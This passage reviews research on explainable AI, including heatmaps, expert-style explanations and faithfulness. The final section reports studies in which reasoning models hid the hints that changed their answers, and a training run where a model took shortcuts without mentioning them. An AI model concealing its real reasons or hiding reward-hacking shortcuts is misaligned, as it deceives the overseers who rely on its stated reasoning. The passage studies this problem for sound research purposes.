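The most direct evidence for coherence comes from two earlier studies that Lachner and Nückles cite, one by Gilabert and colleagues and one by Linderholm and colleagues. Both teams revised texts to make them more coherent, which avoids the problem of comparing different authors. According to Lachner and Nückles, the coherent texts encouraged students to process the material more actively. However, the texts were teaching materials, not explanations of an expert's decision.

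Coherence probably has little to do with the success of labelled arrows. Arrows with the labels "black cap reaches below the eye" and "dull greenish yellow" worked well, even though the labels are fragments with no stated connection. A theory of reading may therefore explain why cardiologists' paragraphs help, but not why a field guide does.

### What the speaker and listener share

The psychologist Herbert Clark studied how speakers rely on common ground, the knowledge they share with their listeners. A radiologist who refers to "this blob" relies on the listener to see which blob is meant. According to Grice's principles of conversation, a speaker should also give just enough information and keep it relevant. Kaufman and Kirsh's finding that radiologists say less to colleagues than to students fits both ideas.

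This shows that experts try to adapt, but not that listeners benefit. Experts may also adapt only partly. Lachner and Nückles report that, in an earlier study of texts for novices, medical experts used as many advanced concepts as medical students did. They conclude that the experts had adapted their wording but not the structure of their explanations.

A 2005 experiment that Nückles describes gives direct evidence that adapting an explanation to the listener can help. Laypeople learned more from computer specialists who had accurate information about what the laypeople knew. This result supports finding out about the listener, which is harder to copy than an expert's words. Kaufman and Kirsh note that two people in conversation soon learn what they can assume about each other. A recorded explanation fits only the kind of listener the expert had in mind.

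Pazzani and colleagues trained a network to predict both a bird's family and its species. For one photograph, the heatmap for "hawk" highlighted the beak and eye, and the heatmap for "red-shouldered hawk" also highlighted the wing. They assumed that a novice would want to know why the bird was a hawk, and that a more advanced birdwatcher would want to know why it was a red-shouldered hawk. But they acknowledge that the system has no way to detect whether a user already knows about the sharp beak.

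Applying Grice's principles also leads to different explanations for different purposes. Soltani and colleagues use them to justify averaging heatmaps, which removes irrelevant areas but also adds field marks that aren't necessary for the identification. A second mark is useful to someone who wants to learn the species, even though it is too much information for identifying one duck.

### Comparing the machine's explanation with one's own

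Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, offer a more precise theory of how people understand the system. They propose that people initially expect an AI to answer as they would. When people see a heatmap, they compare it with the one they would have drawn for each possible answer. The closer the match, the more likely they think the AI is to have given that answer.

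The theory uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence:

*P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ<sub>c′</sub> p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)*

*P(c | x)* is the person's belief, before seeing an explanation, that the AI gave answer *c* to image *x*. *P(c | e, x)* is the belief after seeing heatmap *e*. The sum covers all the possible answers *c′*. The remaining term describes how well the heatmap fits an answer:

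*p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − sim)]*

Here *sim* measures how similar the AI's heatmap is to the person's own heatmap for that answer. It is 1 if both have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap. The number *λ* controls how quickly the fit falls as the heatmaps become less similar.

For example, a user might see a photograph of a goldeneye with a grebe behind it and think there is an 80% chance that the AI answered "goldeneye" and a 20% chance that it answered "grebe". The user would highlight only the goldeneye for the first answer and only the grebe for the second. The AI's heatmap gives the goldeneye an importance of 0.28 and the grebe 0.96. These numbers are also its similarities to the heatmaps the user would draw for the two answers.

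| Invented example, with *λ* = 4 | "Goldeneye" | "Grebe" |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the heatmap | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Similarity to the user's own heatmap | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| exp[−4(1 − *sim*)] | 0.056 | 0.852 |
| Belief after the heatmap | 0.21 | 0.79 |

The *λ* in front of the exponential is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Because of the heatmap, the user now believes the AI probably answered "grebe".

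Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 everyday pictures, 59 of which a network had misclassified. Participants chose which of two labels the network had given. Forty-one saw only the pictures and 46 also saw heatmaps. Others drew the regions they thought important for each label. Without heatmaps, people expected the network to be right 73% of the time. Heatmaps made predictions about 14 percentage points more accurate when the network was wrong and slightly less accurate when it was right.

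The theory's predictions for individual pictures correlated strongly with people's answers (0.86). Some of that correlation must come from what people would have guessed without a heatmap, so a better test is to compare the full theory with a version that ignored the heatmaps. The full theory predicted people's answers significantly better.

One weakness is that not all the drawings were explanations. For the correct label, the instructions were just to enclose the object. Someone following them for a goldeneye would outline the whole duck, whereas a birdwatcher explaining the identification would point to its face.

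### What this predicts for experts and novices

Experts have a clear idea of what an explanation for each answer should look like. According to the theory, a heatmap in an unexpected place should therefore be strong evidence to them that the machine gave a different answer. Experts should be good at detecting the machine's mistakes from its explanations, if these look different when the machine is wrong.

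An explanation modelled on experts could remove that difference. If a system always gives the reasons an expert would give for its answer, the explanation will seem familiar to an expert whether or not the system used those reasons. The expert may then overestimate how closely the system's reasoning matches their own.

The melanoma study only weakly supports this prediction, because clinicians trusted the system only slightly more when its reasons were similar to their own. The clinicians' reasons also differed so widely that no single explanation could have resembled them all.

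A novice has a vague explanation or none. Someone who knows neither species of goldeneye might highlight the whole duck for both answers. Any heatmap would then match both of the novice's own equally well, so it would not change the novice's belief. Ford and Keane's results are consistent with this, since people found it much harder to spot a network's mistakes in unfamiliar numerals. But Ford and Keane used example images rather than heatmaps, and everyone in Yang and colleagues' experiment knew the categories, so the prediction for novices is untested.

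The theory also implies that heatmaps can fail to show even an expert which of two similar species the machine chose. A birdwatcher would highlight the face patch for both species of goldeneye, so the heatmap again fits both equally. A label such as "round patch" could show which one the machine chose, but Yang and colleagues have tested their theory only on heatmaps.

### Whether rules are easier to use

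Experts often explain with short rules, such as "a round patch means a common goldeneye", whereas many AI methods give each feature a weight. In *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 online participants used one or both kinds of explanation to predict an AI's answers about the quality of wines or the type of mushrooms. The rules formed a small decision tree, and people followed it by comparing one measurement at a time with a threshold. With weights, people multiplied each measurement by a number and added up the results.

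When people who learned from rules had to remember the rules instead of seeing them, their accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wine. People who learned from weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view.

Neither format was always better. Rules beat weights for mushrooms when the explanation was in view (78.7% to 65.6%), but weights beat rules for wine when people worked from memory (72.3% to 63.9%). The researchers suggest that rules suited the mushroom data because the relationship between measurements and answers was less linear and the tree was slightly smaller.

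To explain these results, they built a computer model of a user. In the model, people recall a piece of an explanation more easily if they have used it often and recently. They choose between ways of reasoning by weighing accuracy against time:

*V = U − γT*

Here *V* is the value of a way of reasoning, *U* is the chance that it gives the right answer, *T* is the time it takes and *γ* is the penalty for spending time. The model's average accuracy closely followed people's across 12 conditions, although the researchers had fitted it to the same people's answers.

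A decision tree is hard to remember because each step depends on the one before. If someone has a 90% chance of recalling each of six pieces of a tree, the chance of recalling all six is 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 53%. When an explanation uses weights instead, people can manage by remembering that more alcohol counts towards one answer and more acidity towards the other. This reasoning also implies that larger trees should be harder to use, but the study found no significant difference between trees with two levels and trees with three.

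A program produced the rules and the participants weren't experts, so the study doesn't directly test experts' rules. It does suggest that experts' rules should be easiest to use when a subject has one or two decisive features. A field mark for a goldeneye is like a decision tree with a single step. The birdwatcher who identified the Bell's vireo added up many weak clues, which is closer to using weights. Turning that explanation into strict rules might make it harder to remember and less accurate.

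### Showing which way the evidence points

The same three researchers found more support for contrast in a second study, *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026). They compared importance scores, which showed only how much each measurement mattered, with signed scores, which also showed whether it counted for or against an answer. They first asked 20 students to think aloud as they predicted an AI's answers. All the students who saw signed scores added up the evidence for and against.

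When the scores were unsigned, some students tried to work out the missing directions from earlier examples. Others looked for earlier cases with similar values for the most important measurements. A few learned patterns in the scores and ignored the measurements, which is a mistake because the importance of a measurement depends on its value.

The researchers then fitted models of these strategies to the answers of 335 online participants. In 22% to 35% of sessions with unsigned scores, the answers best matched a strategy of ignoring the explanation. The researchers attribute this to the lack of contrast, and suggest that heatmaps may be harder to interpret when they leave out evidence against an answer.

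When people could see the scores, signed scores made them only marginally more accurate than unsigned ones did. Contrast may therefore make people's reasoning more consistent without improving their answers much. The participants were again lay people working with tables of numbers, so the results may not apply to dermatologists looking at moles.

### Authority, information and time

Expert-modelled explanations might also help for reasons unrelated to the five premises. For example, people may defer to authority, as Hegdé and Bart's participants seem to have done. Deference can't easily explain the bird experiment, though, because students had to guess before they saw the arrows.

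These explanations might also help because they contain more information. Labelled arrows, for example, contain more than a heatmap or a name. But captions with the same words as successful labels didn't help people learn to tell rocks apart, nor did descriptions of features that didn't separate the rocks. On the racetrack, novices who heard reasons as well as instructions did no better than those who heard only instructions. More information alone doesn't seem to be enough, but the bird experiment doesn't rule out that the arrows worked because they added the right facts, whatever their source.

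Learners might also spend longer on an expert's explanation. The bird experiment didn't rule this out, but Lachner and Nückles did, by giving every student the same amount of time.

Even with equal total time, readers have less time for each concept when a text contains more of them. In Lachner and Nückles's two example explanations, a reader with 25 minutes could spend about 63 seconds on each of the cardiologist's 24 concepts but only 29 seconds on each of the medical student's 52. If the texts in the experiment differed in the same way, some of the benefit they attribute to coherence could have come from having less to study. Comparing texts with the same number of concepts would separate the effect of coherence from the effect of having fewer concepts to study.

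## Whether an expert-like explanation is true of the machine

Labelled arrows can teach a student to identify a duck without showing how the program identified it. The main objection to modelling explanations on experts is that a machine may reach its answer on different grounds from an expert's. If designers then make its explanation resemble an expert's, the explanation will misrepresent those grounds. Someone who believes it may learn about ducks but misjudge the machine, and so trust it in the wrong cases. Such an explanation could still pass the imitation test, because the judges compare it with what experts say and not with what the machine did.

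### Two networks and two field marks

The two bird classifiers that Pazzani and colleagues trained on the same data show how this can happen. Each network's heatmap highlighted only one of the two field marks that birdwatchers use. A label naming both marks would be right about the bird and wrong about each network. (This assumes that the heatmaps were accurate. Covering each mark in turn and watching the network's score would have been a more direct check.)

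The simple duck network, which adds up a face mark and a wing mark, shows what a user could get wrong. Suppose each mark counts as +1 if it looks like a common goldeneye's, −1 if it looks like a Barrow's and 0 if it is hidden. The table gives the probability of "common goldeneye" for photographs of a common goldeneye.

| Invented example | Face only (weights 4 and 0) | Wing only (weights 0 and 4) | Both marks (weights 2 and 2) |
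|---|---|---|---|
| Both marks visible | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Face hidden | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Wing hidden | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Shadow makes the wing look like a Barrow's | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The three networks behave identically on an ordinary photograph, but an explanation that names both marks is true only of the network that uses both. A user who believes it about the face-only network will expect a fairly reliable answer when the duck's head is tucked away, but will get a guess. A shadow on the wing is enough to make the wing-only network confidently wrong, even when the correct face patch is plainly visible.

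Designers could make the two-mark explanation truer by changing the machine. Soltani and colleagues averaged the heatmaps of 11 networks. If a program also averaged the networks' answers, it would depend on more than one mark. Averaging the answers of the face-only and wing-only networks gives 0.74 when the face is hidden, which is at least better than a guess. If the program averages only the heatmaps and takes its answer from one network, the explanation still describes a different machine from the one the user has.

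### Users who want to learn about birds

Pazzani and colleagues reply that some users care more about telling the birds apart than about how a particular network operates. That is a good answer for a student who has many species to learn. The student can use the explanation like a field guide, which doesn't misdescribe a neural network because nobody reads it as a description of one.

But users may well take an arrow next to a program's answer to show the reason for that answer. The birders interviewed for *Help Me Help the AI* valued named features and matched bird parts both for learning to identify birds and for verifying the app's answers. An explanation that is true of the bird but not of the app can help people learn, but it is a poor guide to whether the app's answer is based on good evidence.

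The reply also works best when the answer is right. If a program mistakes a common goldeneye for a Barrow's and displays a standard text about Barrow's, the text correctly describes that species but not the duck in the photograph. An expert might notice that the duck's patch is round, but a novice might conclude that this is what a crescent looks like.

A program could avoid some of this confusion by giving two separate explanations, one of how to distinguish the species and one of what the network relied on. No experiment described so far has tested whether users would keep the two apart.

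### Explanations that didn't fit the answer

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when an explanation is wrong. A short bird identification test divided the 136 participants into 83 experts (average score 84%) and 53 non-experts (39%). Each participant then identified 12 birds, first alone and then with a program's answer and an explanation. The researchers chose the birds so that the program identified exactly half of them correctly.

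Some participants saw a computer-generated sentence about the bird, such as one mentioning a yellow belly, a striped breast and a grey head. Others saw the three training photographs that were most similar according to the program's features. Half of the explanations were incorrect, meaning that the sentence didn't fit the species the program had named or that at least two of the photographs showed other species.

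| Birds identified correctly | Non-experts, sentences | Non-experts, photographs | Experts, sentences | Experts, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 6% | 8% | 48% | 46% |
| With the program's answer and explanation | 46% | 43% | 57% | 55% |

The non-experts could identify almost nothing alone, so nearly all of their correct answers came from accepting the program's answer. With correct explanations, whether sentences or photographs, they were 49% accurate, about as good as the program. With incorrect explanations, their accuracy fell to 43% for sentences and 37% for photographs. Mismatched photographs made them significantly less likely to accept a correct answer, while incorrect sentences had no significant effect on this.

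Experts had a different problem. When they had identified a bird correctly and the program then gave a wrong answer, they kept their own answer 57% of the time if the three photographs didn't all match the program's answer, but only 29% of the time if they did. Sentences again made no significant difference.

This is awkward for anyone who wants explanations to support the machine's answer as well as an expert's would. It also shows that "incorrect" can mean several things. In one case, the program called a Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler, but the three similar photographs in its explanation all showed Tennessee warblers. Morrison and colleagues count this explanation as incorrect because it doesn't fit the answer. Yet it accurately showed that the program's own features had placed the bird among Tennessee warblers. Replacing those photographs with three of orange-crowned warblers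 would have made the explanation "correct" but removed this clue to the program's mistake.

The researchers also varied the tone, using words such as "definitely" in some explanations and "might be" in others. Tone made no significant difference to whether people relied on the program appropriately, though one might expect a machine that copies human experts' frequent hedging to be easier to judge. The hedges in this experiment were unconnected with the program's real uncertainty, so participants would have been wrong to rely on them.

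Wrong explanations can also harm people's performance once they no longer have the machine's help. *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), a study of 160 people, found that incorrect explanations led participants to infer flawed ways of doing the task, which then impaired their own performance. The task was to classify architectural styles with the help of written explanations, according to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), which reviews this line of research. This is worrying for systems meant to teach novices, because an expert-modelled explanation was supposed to help them understand the domain even if it misdescribed the machine.

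Neither experiment directly tests the objection, which concerns explanations that are right about the subject but wrong about the machine. The incorrect explanations in the experiments were wrong about the subject or didn't fit the answer. In the bird study, researchers checked the sentences against a field guide, not the network. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* likewise concludes that such studies don't establish how an explanation's correctness about the machine affects people's understanding of its decisions.

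### Making the machine use the reasons it gives

Another way to address the objection is to build a machine that computes its answers only from the features cited in its explanations, as a concept bottleneck model does.

The melanoma detector that Chanda and colleagues described in 2024 diagnoses melanoma when it finds at least two signs. If it reports only grey patterns and black dots near the edge, they are the whole reason for the diagnosis, and removing either would reverse it. If it reports three signs, removing one would not change the diagnosis. A user who knows the rule can work this out without further explanation.

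Training on dermatologists' annotations also changed which parts of an image the network relied on, not just the explanations it gave. In the detector's heatmaps, the average importance of a pixel inside the lesion was about 36 times that of a pixel outside it, compared with about 4 times for an ordinary network. The areas the detector relied on also overlapped more with the areas that clinicians marked (0.48 against 0.39, where 1 is a perfect match).

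The weak point is the step from the image to the named features. Chanda and colleagues call a related problem the interpretability gap. If a heatmap highlights the lower left of a mole, a dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will assume that the machine used it. The machine may have responded to something else in the same place, such as a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark. Naming the feature helps only if the score for that name depends on the feature. In the bird models that Saralajew and colleagues audited, some scores for wings and tails depended on the head.

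Chanda and colleagues tested their explanations for faithfulness by scrambling the pixels that the heatmap marked as important and measuring how much the network's output changed. This shows whether the highlighted area affects the output, but not whether the network recognised "grey patterns" there or some other property of the same pixels.

### The melanoma detector with two outputs

The later melanoma detector, which the team used in the eye-tracking study, keeps only part of this design. According to the Methods section in Chanda and colleagues' paper, the network has two output layers, called prediction heads, one for the diagnosis and one for the named characteristics. The diagnosis is therefore not calculated from the characteristics that the dermatologist sees.

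The team made this change because few images had annotations, and a network trained only on those did not generalise well enough. Training corrects the diagnosis, the characteristics and the areas the network relies on when an image is annotated, but only the diagnosis when it is not. The network could therefore learn a sign of melanoma that is not on the dermatologists' list, and base its diagnosis on that sign while its explanation mentioned grey patterns.

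The two heads share the rest of the network, so when one predicts melanoma, the other will often predict signs of melanoma. But nothing in the described training forces them to agree or makes one depend on the other. The explanation is therefore more like a second prediction by the same network than an account of how it reached the diagnosis. It can still be useful, since a dermatologist can check whether the named sign is present, but finding the sign doesn't show that the machine based its diagnosis on it.

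The distinction would matter most on unfamiliar images. The detector's balanced accuracy was 86.5% on images from the clinics that supplied its training data, but 76.9% on images from a clinic that did not. A doctor at a new clinic would want to know whether the diagnosis depends on the lesion or on something peculiar to the training images, and couldn't tell from the characteristics.

The dermatologists in the eye-tracking study were more accurate with this detector's explanations, whereas the explanations of the earlier, more tightly connected detector did not significantly improve accuracy. The studies differed in too many ways to attribute the difference to the design. Still, a gain in accuracy is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

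### Experts reconstruct their reasons too

A third reply to the objection is that human experts don't meet the standard being applied to machines. The radiologists Kaufman and Kirsh recorded did not always explain an X-ray in the order they had thought about it, and the ultrasound experts behind *eXplainMR* often couldn't say why they had moved the probe as they did.

In *Reconstructive Expert System Explanation* (1992), Michael Wick and William Thompson made reconstruction a design principle for expert systems, the rule-based advice programs of the 1980s and 1990s. The usual explanation was a trace of the rules the program had applied, which suited the engineers who maintained it better than the people who used it. Wick and Thompson argued that a good explanation often has to reorganise the program's reasoning and add knowledge to support the conclusion. They therefore treated explanation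 as a separate problem that required its own knowledge.

Their complaint about traces is very close to the San Diego group's complaint about heatmaps thirty years later. Their principle covers two different kinds of change. An explanation can leave out steps or put them in a clearer order and still be true of the program, but it is false of the program if it adds a reason the program never used, however well that reason supports the conclusion.

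An expert system's rules were already written in experts' terms, so a reconstructed explanation started from something similar to an expert's own, and an engineer who doubted it could read the trace of the rules applied. A neural network has no such readable trace, so the user often has nothing to check a reconstructed explanation against.

The comparison with human experts also leaves out the other reasons people have to trust them. A patient can rely on a radiologist's training and on the fact that radiologists tend to make the kinds of mistake other radiologists expect, whereas a network can fail in ways no person would. Experts' imperfect knowledge of their own reasoning is a good reason not to demand a complete account from a machine, but it doesn't justify presenting somebody else's reasoning as the machine's.

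### Robots with human-sounding reasons

*The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) studied how people respond to reasons of this kind. Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The same program controlled all three robots, so they took exactly the same actions. In each situation, the program gave every possible action a number estimating how well it would turn out, and chose the action with the highest number.

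The robots differed only in how they explained themselves. One gave reasons in everyday language, which a separate neural network had generated to sound like a person thinking aloud. Another only announced its moves, for example "I will move right". The third displayed the program's numbers without explaining what they meant.

The participants were 96 students on an AI course and 53 online workers with no knowledge of programming or AI. They ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence and how confident they were that each robot could do the task. The robot that gave human-sounding reasons ranked highest overall. Its odds of a higher ranking were 5.5 times those of the robot that announced its moves.

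Students trained in AI also ranked the robot that gave reasons above the other two on every quality, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how highly they ranked it. One student thought it must have "a great deal of intelligence" to talk as it did. But it was exactly as intelligent as the other two, and its reasons played no part in choosing its actions. Some of them, such as "I'm not just winning at life, I'm biwinning!", could hardly have done so.

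An explanation can be true of the machine and still give people a false impression of it. The numbers were the only explanation taken directly from the decision, and they misled people too. The students ranked the robot with numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves, even though they found it harder to understand. Many believed they could use the numbers to find faults, although the numbers didn't show why one action was better than another. Some of the people without AI training thought the robot was intelligent because they couldn't understand its numbers.

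Ehsan and colleagues measured people's impressions of the robots and did not ask anyone to predict what a robot would do next. The two groups also differed in more than their knowledge of AI, since one group were students at a single university and the other were online workers. The comparison between the robots is stronger, because everyone saw all three and the robots' actions were identical. It shows that plausible reasons can raise people's opinion of a machine even when its behavior is the same.

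### Reasons written by language models

Language models make the problem more common because they can write fluent reasons in the style of almost any expert. They learn to do this partly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, including medical reports and field guides. This teaches them what an expert would probably write about a case, but it doesn't by itself teach them to report the calculations that produced their own answer.

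Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can affect the answer. When the text gives the reasons a bird expert would give, the model might have used those reasons, or the text might be a plausible argument for an answer that something else had already determined.

Researchers can test whether an explanation is true of a model by planting a cause for its answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 mentioned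 it 39% of the time.

Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The hints were also artificial. But the method would suit expert-modelled explanations well. A researcher could attach a misleading note from a colleague to an X-ray, then count how often a model that followed the note explained its diagnosis only by features of the lungs.

Training can make a model's stated reasons less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but this did not mean it took fewer. The share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

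The incident involved shortcuts on tasks, not explanations for users, so it doesn't show what would happen if a company trained a diagnostic model to sound like a radiologist. But the incentive would be similar. If raters reward explanations that cite recognised signs of disease and mark down those that mention a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, the model can score better either by ceasing to use the label or by ceasing to mention it. Raters who see only the explanation can't tell which has happened. To find out, they would have to remove the label and see whether the diagnosis changes.
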